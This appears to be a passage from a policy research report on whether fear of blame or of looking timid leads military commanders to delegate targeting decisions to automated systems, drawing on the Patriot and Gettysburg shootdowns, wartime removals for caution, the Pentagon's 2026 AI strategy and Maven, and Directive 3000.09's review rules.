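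The British board of inquiry found several causes. It concluded that the battery's crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because nobody had tightened them to match the weapons Iraq had. The crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which cut the crew off from the wider picture, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The crew made the final decision to launch, but had little to base it on except the computer's classification.

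The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would have to act before a missile could launch. On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in his book on autonomous weapons that headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

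These operators were ideal candidates for Elish's crumple zone because they were young, sat closest to the weapon, and depended on a machine that was wrong. Yet the Army is not known to have punished anyone in either battery, though a private reprimand could have escaped notice. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The board also criticised the poor performance of the identification systems, so the technology's reputation suffered, at least among specialists.

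Commanders believed that the safeguard against repeating the first error had put people back in control, but the people giving the order did not understand what it would do.

### The Gettysburg

Just before 2:30 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were preparing to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles. The crew of one jet ejected, and the jet was lost. The missile fired at the other jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

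A warship recognises its own side partly through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a coded challenge that only a friendly transponder can answer, and Link 16, a data network over which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing aboard the Gettysburg for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead was also having trouble. The watch in the combat centre had just changed, and according to The Washington Times (2025) the new operators did not know that IFF was faulty. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, and the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

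The Gettysburg had also operated with the rest of the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Air Force Times quotes an officer who complained that the group never had a chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

Investigators blamed the captain, Justin Hodges, more than anyone else, though their report, which the Navy released in December 2025, does not name him. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, and elsewhere). They found that he had lost track of the situation, that his team could not help him recover, and that earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control" had constrained him. They also thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew. They treated ignorance of a fault as part of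 the failure, although it might help a commander in a war-crimes trial.

Hodges was not the only person blamed. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that, according to the investigators, people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report, the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to hold fire. When he signed the investigation, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote, unusually for a senior officer, that "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. He added that a more accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better support for the ships.

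The Navy also blamed the machine. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was in the software of ships across the fleet, and the service has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a harsher account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the investigation came out. He writes that Aegis automatically challenges a target before launch and will not fire if it receives the right code. But on this ship, the software tended to delay IFF replies, position reports from Link 16, and reports from electronic-warfare operators. One of those operators had recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and the report got stuck in the system. Eyer says the Navy's engineers delivered the software with these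 faults and did not tell the crew. He relies on unnamed informants, though the official statements about IFF support part of his account. He also blames the crew for not reporting that a backup tracking system was out of action.

### Whether the captain lost his command

Hodges left the Gettysburg on 30 January 2025, and sources describe his departure differently. Air Force Times writes that he "was relieved from his post" and mentions this alongside the Navy's refusal to discuss other accountability actions, which reads like a firing. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) cites Navy officials who say he left on schedule and under regular circumstances. He had taken command in February 2023 and served about two years, which is the standard tour according to The Washington Times.

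Some of the confusion probably comes from naval vocabulary. *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025), a notice on the Navy's website, states that Captain John Lucas "relieved" Hodges, the usual naval term for taking over from another officer. It mentions no loss of confidence and quotes Hodges thanking his crew. It is more likely that his tour ended routinely. Eyer agrees that Hodges was not fired, but is sure that Hodges's career is over.

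The Navy redacted the names and punishments from its report, so what else happened to him is not public. A senior officer told reporters that he felt no "obligation to publish those results to the world". After accounts by the pilot of the lost jet reached social media, investigators attributed the leak to anger, apparently among the aircrew, that nobody was preventing a repeat and that accountability seemed to be lacking.

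The Navy publicly removed the Truman's captain within days of the carrier's collision. Seven weeks before the collision, another ship had destroyed a friendly jet. Oddly, that ship's captain left five weeks later with a ceremony.

### How well the idea fits

Investigators protected Aegis by blaming the crew of the Vincennes, but the Pentagon then protected the crew. The case therefore better illustrates how errors are explained than how they affect careers. The Patriot operators had the least control and received little official blame. The captain of the Gettysburg did receive most of the blame, but the Navy also criticised his superiors and admitted that the software was defective. If investigators were right that the crew had enough information to hold fire, he also had some control over the outcome.

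First accounts also call for caution because they can mislead about who or what was responsible. In March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American jets, which sounded like another missile battery error, as with the Patriot. The War Zone then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had shot them down.

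If Hodges left routinely, no commander is publicly known to have lost a post over any of the four shootdowns, whereas all four of the Navy captains in the recent ship collisions lost theirs. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that *b*, the chance of a sanction after a wrongful attack, is low when an automated system takes part. Even if half of all commanders in this position lost their posts, four in a row would keep them about 6% of the time, and two of these four cases involved the same weapon in the same war. The lack of sanctions may also be due to self-defence rather than automation, since all four crews believed they were under attack and armed forces tend to forgive mistakes made in self-defence. Separating the two explanations would take laboratory experiments.

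### Refusing the machine or removing the people

An officer who has read Elish might decide never to work with a machine whose errors could be blamed on them. A ship's captain can seldom avoid such machines, because nobody can defend a ship against cruise missiles at night by eye. The captain can still hold fire until somebody confirms what the target is. But Glenn Brindel lost his command, received a reprimand and retired early after his frigate, the Stark, held fire against an attacking Iraqi jet in 1987. Fourteen months later Rogers fired on an airliner and kept his career. Any captain in the Gulf who compared the two cases would have concluded that firing was safer for his own career.

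The opposite response is to ask for full automation, so that no operator is close enough to blame. Elish reports that Google's self-driving car programme did something like this when its engineers gave up on a car that would hand over to a human driver in difficult moments, because they could not make the handover safe. A Patriot operator might well prefer full automation too. It would protect the commander less, because the commander would still decide whether to switch the system on and in which mode, and would be the nearest human to blame once the operator was gone.

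An officer who wants a system to keep a "human in the loop" may want that human to be someone else. Preferences differ by rank. The operator would like to be out of the loop, the commander might want an operator in it, and an admiral might prefer the order to carry a commander's name.

Fear of blame could also make a captain ask more questions without delegating any less. The Gettysburg's crew did not properly report their broken equipment. Had Hodges told the strike group in writing that his ship could not reliably recognise friendly aircraft, the admiral would have had to act on the warning or answer for ignoring it. A captain can also demand a list of known software faults before relying on the software, though if Eyer is right the Navy does not normally provide one. Either step would give the captain something to show an investigator and would probably make the ship safer.

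All of this assumes that officers see the machine mainly as a danger to their careers, but a commander with an expensive and controversial new system may have as much to gain from showing that it works as to lose when it fails. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes a naval magazine article by Commander David Carlson, who captained a frigate near the Vincennes. Carlson wrote that other officers had nicknamed the cruiser "Robo Cruiser", and he suspected that its crew "felt a need to prove the viability of Aegis". This was a guess by an officer who plainly disliked how the ship behaved.

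## Wartime history: officers removed for too much caution

In wartime, superiors have punished cautious commanders with penalties ranging from a desk job to execution by firing squad. These cases bear on the chance that an officer is sanctioned when a mission fails because of slowness, which is *c* in the model of the commander's choice.

### Byng, Troubridge and Article 99

In 1756 the British government sent Admiral John Byng to save the garrison of Minorca, which a French army was besieging. He fought the French fleet off the island in May, but held back to keep his ships in formation while the leading ones took heavy damage, and the French got away. After a council of war he sailed back to Gibraltar, and the garrison surrendered. A court-martial cleared him of cowardice but convicted him of failing to do his utmost against the enemy. Since 1749 the law had required a death sentence for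 that offence. The judges asked for mercy, George II refused it, and marines shot Byng on the deck of a warship in March 1757.

Byng, who was executed for being too cautious, had reason to keep his fleet in formation. The navy had dismissed another admiral, Thomas Mathews, for attacking off Toulon in 1744 with his fleet in disorder, and Byng mentioned Mathews to his flag captain during the battle.

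Voltaire joked that the English shot an admiral now and then to encourage the others. The naval historian N. A. M. Rodger thinks Byng's execution did encourage other officers, strengthening a culture of aggression that Britain's opponents lacked. That is hard to prove, since British crews also had more practice at sea.

In August 1914, Rear-Admiral Ernest Troubridge was chasing the German battlecruiser Goeben through the Mediterranean with four older, slower cruisers. He had orders not to engage a superior force, and he gave up the chase after his flag captain persuaded him that the Goeben's longer-ranged guns made it one. The Goeben reached Constantinople and helped bring the Ottoman Empire into the war. A court-martial acquitted Troubridge that November, but the navy never gave him another command at sea.

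Troubridge's case may have influenced another admiral, Christopher Cradock, before the trial began. Cradock was hunting a stronger German squadron off South America and wrote that he would take care not to suffer Troubridge's fate. On 1 November 1914 he attacked the squadron off Coronel, in Chile, and died with about 1,600 men. Historians still argue over his motives, because his orders were muddled and he may have believed that the Admiralty expected him to fight. But commanders rarely put in writing, as he did, that they were thinking about what had happened to a cautious colleague.

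American military law still has a version of Byng's offence. Article 99 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, on misbehaviour before the enemy, allows the death penalty for anyone who "willfully fails to do his utmost" to engage an enemy it is their duty to engage. The word "willfully" might have saved Byng, though the same article also punishes neglect that endangers a unit. By contrast, attacking without properly verifying the target is not in itself a war crime. Because superiors can replace American commanders who hesitate, those commanders seldom need to worry about prosecution under Article 99.

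### The submarine captains of 1942

The best-documented removals for caution occurred in the American submarine force during the first year of the war with Japan. Clay Blair wrote in *Silent Victory*, his 1975 history of the campaign, that about 40 of 135 captains lost their commands in 1942 because of poor health, battle fatigue or a lack of results, "mostly the last". The common belief that the Navy purged a third of its submarine captains for timidity comes from this passage.

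Junge checked the claim against patrol records and could confirm 29 removals among 131 captains. Fourteen followed poor patrols. Ten captains left because of their physical or mental health, some at their own request. Three were reportedly removed for bad planning or bad luck, and two for unrecorded reasons. The confirmed removals amount to 22% of the captains in about a year, which is lower than claimed but still far above the roughly 1% that is normal in peacetime. However, only 11% of the captains lost their submarines for poor patrols.

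Some of those fourteen officers do not appear to have been timid. Four had received the Navy Cross, the service's second-highest award for valour, for the same patrols that supposedly produced nothing. Five later commanded submarines again. The Navy removed Marvin Kennedy from the submarine Wahoo for lack of aggression, but he had won a Silver Star on the patrol that led to his removal, and he later won another in command of a destroyer.

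American torpedoes were also to blame for poor results. They ran too deep, exploded early or did not explode at all, and HistoryNet describes captains watching the wakes pass beneath their targets. The Navy did not fix the last major fault until the autumn of 1943. A captain could therefore lose his command because of defective torpedoes, which comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone. It is unclear how many of the fourteen had fired bad torpedoes.

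Junge suspects that most of the cautious captains were doing what the Navy had trained them to do. Pre-war doctrine favoured attacking from underwater by sonar, which was safer for the submarine but less likely to hit the target. An officer who follows an approved procedure is no longer protected by it once superiors stop favouring it.

These records allow a rough estimate of *c*. American submarines made almost 200 patrols in the first thirteen months of the war. On 76 of them the captain attacked nothing, and only 64 led to a confirmed sinking. If failure means a patrol without an attack, fourteen removals come to about 18% of failures. If it means a patrol without a confirmed sinking, they come to about 10%. (Some captains had several bad patrols, so the risk to each captain was higher than the risk per patrol.)

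Only five of 114 American submarine patrols in the Atlantic sank a ship, but no captain there is documented as having lost his command over an unproductive patrol. The navy apparently tolerated a lack of results there while punishing it in the Pacific. To estimate *c*, an officer would have needed to know what his particular admiral expected.

### Ghormley, Lucas and Dowdy

Vice Admiral Robert Ghormley commanded the South Pacific during the fight for Guadalcanal, working from a ship in a harbour hundreds of miles away. In October 1942 Admiral Nimitz replaced him with William Halsey, having concluded that Ghormley was too pessimistic and too tired to win the campaign. Ghormley later held a naval command in Hawaii.

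Major General John Lucas landed an American corps at Anzio, south of Rome, in January 1944 and met almost no resistance. He spent the following days building up his beachhead while German troops gathered in the hills around it. His superior, General Mark Clark, replaced him after a month. Lucas became the standard example of a general who missed his chance, but Clark had given him vague orders and warned him not to take risks. Many historians think that if he had rushed inland with two divisions, the Germans would have cut him off. He later commanded an army in the United States.

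Colonel Joe Dowdy led one of the three Marine regiments driving on Baghdad in 2003. He hesitated outside Nasiriyah, where other marines were in heavy fighting, and decided against pushing through the town of Kut. Major General James Mattis, who wanted speed above almost everything and also thought Dowdy was exhausted, removed him on 4 April, in the third week of the invasion. Marines argued afterwards about whether Dowdy had been too slow or had rightly put his troops' lives ahead of the timetable.

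Dowdy's case is the most relevant of the three for a modern officer because nobody accused him of losing a battle. His regiment was advancing, but Mattis wanted it to advance faster.

### Ricks's argument about firing generals

*The Generals* (2012), by the journalist Thomas Ricks, is about removals like these. History News Network quotes him as counting 16 generals relieved for cause out of the 155 who led American army divisions in combat in the Second World War, plus at least five corps commanders. The Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, had removed at least 600 officers before the United States entered the war. Ricks counts at least five of the removed generals who later led another division in combat. One was Terry Allen, whose superiors had faulted his division for indiscipline rather than slowness.

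These figures therefore include removals for every kind of shortcoming. In *The Generals*, a review of the book, Sapolsky writes that many of the officers Marshall removed early on seemed incompetent or too decrepit for war. But once the fighting started, Marshall encouraged his field commanders to fire subordinates who were "hesitant, pessimistic, and ineffective". Sapolsky also says that very few got a second chance in combat. Five of the 16 is nearly a third, so "very few" is fair only if it covers removed officers of all ranks.

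Ricks argues more broadly that this system decayed. In Korea, Matthew Ridgway replaced several division commanders in early 1951, but the Army presented the changes as routine rotation. From Vietnam onwards, generals rarely fired other generals for poor performance. According to Stars and Stripes, Ricks thinks the job of firing them has fallen to civilian leaders, who seldom remove anyone below four stars. He believes this helps explain why the Army stopped winning wars.

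James Gavin, who led an airborne division in Europe, was willing to fire officers. On the day after D-Day, he ordered a battalion across a causeway and immediately replaced its commander when the man said he "did not feel well". But Gavin thought that by 1945 the Army had gone too far in firing officers and was running out of plausible division commanders, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Marshall system and the new model American general*. Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Generals* complains that the chapters of Ricks's book never properly argue its thesis, so a reader has to assemble it from the dust jacket and the introduction.

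The causal claim is the weakest part of Ricks's account. The United States fought Germany and Japan with huge industrial resources, strong allies and a clear goal, and in Vietnam and Iraq it lacked at least the clear goal. Hitler also fired generals freely, many of them for retreating, and he lost the war. Ricks's account does suggest that *c* has varied widely within one country's military. For a general in Iraq it may have been close to zero, while a Marine colonel there could lose command of his regiment in two weeks.

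### Russian commanders in Ukraine

British defence intelligence reported in May 2022 that Russia had suspended General Sergei Kisel, who commanded an elite tank army, for failing to capture Kharkiv. Moscow rarely explains such changes, so the reason given is an outside assessment. The British analysts expected the removals to make Russian officers push key decisions up to their superiors to avoid blame, rather than act more boldly.

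Officers can also cope with a demand for speed by reporting advances they have not made. In November 2024 Russian military bloggers reported that General Gennady Anashkin had lost command of the southern group of forces after his units falsely claimed to have taken villages near Siversk. If the bloggers were right, officers below him had protected their careers through false reports, without retaining or delegating a decision.

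### When hesitation costs more than error

Halsey's later career shows that a wartime navy can treat aggressive mistakes more leniently than cautious ones. In December 1944, two years after he took over from Ghormley, he sailed his fleet into a typhoon while trying to support the invasion of the Philippines. Three destroyers sank and nearly 800 men died. A court of inquiry put most of the responsibility on him but attributed his errors to the stress of war operations. He kept his command and received a fifth star a year later. Today, a captain could expect to be relieved of command over a collision, even if nobody died.

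The submarine figures can be used as values of *c* in the model from the beginning of the report, with the model's other invented numbers unchanged. In the model, delegating is faster, but superiors are more likely to punish a wrongful strike if the machine made the decision.

| Assumption | Cost of retaining | Cost of delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime: slowness punished 2% of the time | 0.007 | 0.010 |
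| Submarines, lower estimate: 10% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Submarines, higher estimate: 18% | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| As above, with wrongful strikes punished half as often | 0.012 | 0.007 |

An officer who prefers to keep the decision in peacetime has no selfish reason to do so at the lower wartime estimate, and has a selfish reason to give it up at the higher one, though he is just as afraid for his career in the last row as in the first. Forgiving errors strengthens his reason to give up the decision because it halves the extra risk of having trusted a machine. The two choices then break even when superiors punish only 5% of slow failures instead of 10%.

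Mattis could see within days that a regiment was behind schedule, whereas the inquiry into the Minab school strike has run for nine months without a public result. An officer who expects to be promoted or retired before any inquiry finishes may therefore worry more about being removed this week for falling behind schedule.

The motive, though, favours speed. A system that recommended holding fire or flagged a target as a possible school would slow the officer down, and the fear of looking timid would give the officer a reason to ignore it. Commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings before Minab; if so, they overrode a system that favoured caution.

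### Failing to attack and refusing a tool

These officers lost their commands because their superiors wanted someone bolder, not because they had declined to use a machine. Byng kept formation, Lucas stayed on his beachhead, and software would not have got Dowdy's regiment through Kut any sooner. A bolder commander who made every decision personally would presumably have satisfied their superiors.

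Instead of delegating to a machine, an officer under pressure to move faster can let junior officers decide more, approve targets in advance, or ask for looser rules of engagement. A high *c* leads to machine delegation only where human judgement is the main source of delay and the machine removes that delay.

Target approval in a large air campaign may be such a place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If each target needed ten minutes of a commander's independent thought, a day's targets would take 57 hours. Many people share the work, but a headquarters that insisted on ten minutes per target would need far more staff or have to hit fewer targets, and its commander would look slow, much as Dowdy did.

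The closest historical match is the case of the frigate Stark, whose captain lost his command after his crew left an automated defence unused. But the Navy faulted him for failing to defend the ship.

### The current pressure to adopt AI

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026), where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The statement is about how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast commanders approve strikes, but an officer could quote it to justify trusting a new system.

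The strategy ties funding to this preference. It orders officials to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on the results. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office will review the budgets of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy. One of the strategy's seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A critic in Inkstick objects that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is a little overstated, because officials must also measure effects on missions, but usage is much easier to count.

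The Navy followed in July with its own strategy. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy's strategy repeats the trade-off between slowness and imperfect alignment. Its main measure is the average time between capturing new data and producing a military response. A unit will tend to score worse if its commander stops to question the AI's output.

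Maven is now close to standard equipment. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make it a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. His memo calls AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the plan to connect American sensors, weapons and commanders. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes the change largely as a signal to the services to organise training and maintenance. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop it was "a big deal" that Maven could in theory go from proposing targets for human review to directing the targeting itself.

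The number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts and name someone to lead the rollout. Having an account makes it harder for a commander to avoid the system altogether, though it does not oblige anyone to accept a recommendation. Superiors can also cite the account if the commander's unit is slower than a neighbouring one.

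Checks on all this have not kept pace. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Bloomberg (2026) reported that Feinberg's memo promises rigorous testing of Maven and clear lines of accountability for its performance. If the programme's managers are the ones held accountable, a commander who relies on Maven has less to fear.

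There is no public sign that any service grades individual officers on how much they use AI. The January strategy mentions "AI fitness standards" only for the force as a whole. Hegseth came closer to a personal demand in December 2025, when he launched the department's chatbot platform and told all staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", in a message reprinted by Joint Base San Antonio. That platform handles documents and research, and his message set no penalty for ignoring it.

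Colonels and Navy captains seeking promotion to general or admiral will also face a new test, the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, according to a September report, *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026). *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026), which summarises another outlet's report, mentions digital wargames and "AI-enabled evaluations" among the test's formats. The quoted phrase seems to mean that AI will help assess the officers, not that they will be assessed on how they use it. A timed wargame could still reward the candidate who accepts the software's suggestions fastest.

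In the September 2025 speech in which he promised to forgive honest mistakes, Hegseth also called the wish for a blemish-free record the "worst of all incentives", according to the Department of War. If superiors believe him and act accordingly, *b* falls for everyone, and the argument that career fear keeps humans in control becomes much weaker. But officers have heard promises to end the zero-defect mentality before, and may wait to see how the first commander who makes an honest mistake with a machine is treated.

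### The cautious officers nobody removed

In June 1944 Admiral Raymond Spruance kept his fleet close to the landings on Saipan instead of going out to meet the approaching Japanese carriers. Some of his aviators thought he had wasted the chance to destroy them. Nimitz left him in command, and Spruance went on to lead the fleet at Iwo Jima and Okinawa, so he rarely appears in lists of officers punished for caution.

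Byng, Lucas and Dowdy were selected because they were punished for caution, so their cases can't show how often armies punish it. Ricks's book covers more officers, some two dozen generals as The Wilson Quarterly's *Failure to Lead* notes, but he also selected his cases. The stated reasons for removal are unreliable too, because a superior who wants to be rid of an officer in wartime may find "not aggressive enough" the easiest reason to give. Ghormley was worn out and had badly infected teeth, Mattis worried about Dowdy's exhaustion, and Byng was a convenient culprit for a government that had sent him late and with too few men.

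The submarine records are better evidence because they include the captains who returned without sinking a ship and kept their jobs. No comparable list exists for officers who approve targets, and a superior irritated by a justified delay may record it only by writing a slightly less favorable fitness report.

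## Official rules: what weapons reviews and certification protect a commander from

A commander under pressure to use a new weapon can at least point out that lawyers, testers and senior officials have approved it. If the weapon then kills the wrong people, that approval may be the best document in the commander's defence. Its value depends on what those officials examined, which did not include the attack itself.

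### What a weapons review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as with poison gas and blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes suffering with no military purpose, whether users can direct it at a specific military target, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. For autonomous weapons, the targeting question raises the most doubt, because reviewers have to judge from test results how the software will choose targets.

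The protocol leaves the procedure to each state, and no international body checks the result. Only a minority of states are known to review weapons, and few publish their reviews. The United States is not bound by the protocol but has required reviews under its own policy since 1974, and lawyers in each service conduct them.

A review covers a weapon's normal, expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. *Autonomous weapons systems* (Corn, 2016) shows how much expected use matters by comparing the landmine with Phalanx, a gun that automatically fires at missiles approaching a warship. Neither can tell a civilian from a combatant. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but Phalanx causes little concern because hardly anything except an attacking missile flies low and fast towards a warship. If a commander set up the same gun beside a civilian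 airport, the reasoning behind its approval would no longer apply.

Corn wants states to field autonomous weapons only after validating that they will comply with the law of war about as reliably as a soldier, or better. That would put much of the responsibility on the people who develop and buy the weapons. He also thinks military leaders may be especially reluctant to substitute artificial intelligence for human judgment, though he admits this is speculation.

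Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only proposes targets. If a state treats a program like Maven as ordinary office software, an officer who relies on it may have no weapons review to cite.

### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Developers must design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions off.

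Designers must also use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, again to an appropriate degree. If they fully succeeded, the argument that commanders will keep decisions they could not otherwise explain would be much weaker. But the person able to explain the system might be an engineer on another continent, and the commander might need the explanation before firing.

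Testers next try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must establish that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that if it can't, it stops or requests further instructions. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which the directive distinguishes from the lowest possible risk. When the Pentagon approves a weapon, it therefore accepts some errors in advance, and Pyle, the Navy lawyer, would count that in an officer's favour.

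Senior officials then review the weapon twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. By the second review, testing, training and a legal review must be complete, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures.

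Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft against objects such as incoming missiles, when the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against such objects;
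- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Patriot and Aegis appear to belong to the second group when they defend a base or a ship, so the directive would not have required this senior review for the kinds of weapon involved in the four mistaken shootdowns. These weapons would still need testing and a legal review. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably leaves out much targeting software.

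The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason. A commander who receives a weapon under a waiver is legally authorised to use it but has less evidence that it works.

The heads of combatant commands must use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval, and with the training of their operators. They are protected only within those limits. Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must also take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

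Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the 2023 revision was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". The revision also turned a vague process into one that people could complete, which gave commanders a clearer record to cite.

### The update due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and requires a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest available to outsiders.

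The memorandum's accountability section holds commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not address who answers for a mistaken strike. A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Pete Hegseth, warning that a rushed update to the current directive could weaken testing and cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire resulting from decision-support systems' recommendations, a risk the current directive barely addresses.

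The published rules show how officials intended to divide responsibility, but not how often reviewers reject a weapon or whether an investigator has ever accepted an approval as an excuse. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as mostly unwilling to discuss how it applies the directive. Oliverio reported that the responsible-AI office is thinly staffed, which is another reason to doubt that practice matches the rules.

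### General Rendulic's mistake

In the autumn of 1944 General Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway with a German army. He believed that Soviet forces were close behind, so he had the inhabitants driven out and ordered their houses burned to deny the enemy shelter. The Soviet pursuit he feared never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of wanton destruction in 1948, because the situation as it appeared to him at the time could have led him honestly to conclude that military necessity required it. (The judges convicted him of other crimes, committed in Yugoslavia.)

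The Rendulic rule requires a court to judge a commander on the information available at the time, not on what emerged later. The rule does not protect every sincere belief. The Nuremberg judges expected a commander to consider "all the factors and existing possibilities". In its *Galić* judgment of 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have concluded from reasonable use of the available information.

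Official approval can be a large part of that information. Few commanders can test a weapon's software themselves, and it's normally reasonable for them to trust the people whose job is to test it.

### One drone, four strikes

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the Pentagon approves a drone that finds and attacks mobile missile launchers in open desert. Testers ran it 300 times with civilian lorries nearby, and it never attacked one. They can be fairly confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1%, but not that it is zero. A drone with a 1% error rate would get through 300 independent runs without a mistake about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

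If a commander sends the drone over the desert with a trained crew, after checking for known civilian traffic, and it destroys a water tanker, the weapon's approval gives the commander strong protection. The drone was operating in conditions its testers had examined, the commander had no warning of a fault, and the judges in Rendulic's case would have had little to criticise.

Now the commander sends it to the edge of a town, among buses, cranes and fuel lorries. The 300 runs don't show how often it mistakes a crane for a launcher. Filler gives a similar example, in which an algorithm trained in cities flags ordinary rural behaviour as hostile. He argues that the human who relied on the certification without considering the context is then responsible for the failure. The approval documents could even help a prosecutor, because they list the conditions that the commander disregarded.

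In another version, the drone stays over the desert, but a neighbouring unit had reported the day before that its own drone locked on to a lorry. The commander read the report and launched anyway. The Rendulic rule doesn't help much here, because the warning was part of the information available at the time. A commander who had asked the testers about the report and received a credible answer would be in a much better position.

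Finally, suppose a contractor updates the software overnight so that the drone can recognise a new launcher. The directive requires tests to check that such a change hasn't degraded critical safety features. If the change is large enough to take the drone outside its earlier approval, the senior officials must review it again. The testers have completed 20 clean runs when the commander decides not to wait for the rest. A drone with a 14% error rate would complete 20 clean runs about 5% of the time, so the new tests alone put the upper limit on the error rate at 14%, up from 1% before the update. The earlier 300 runs are still useful evidence if the update was minor, but the commander doesn't know whether it was. If nobody told the unit about the update, most of the blame should go to whoever installed it.

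Losing this protection would make a charge of dereliction or a relief for cause much easier to justify, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the required state of mind to convict the commander of a war crime. No rule obliges an admiral to keep confidence in a captain whose weapon was certified, although the findings after Kunduz and Kabul suggest that following procedure helps.

In terms of the earlier model, certification lowers *b*, the chance of a sanction after a wrongful strike, for an officer who delegates within the approved conditions. It probably raises *b* for an officer who delegates outside them. Fear for a career should therefore discourage delegation most when the weapon is used in new surroundings or has just changed. Within the approved conditions, the same fear may encourage delegation, because no certificate covers an officer's own judgment.

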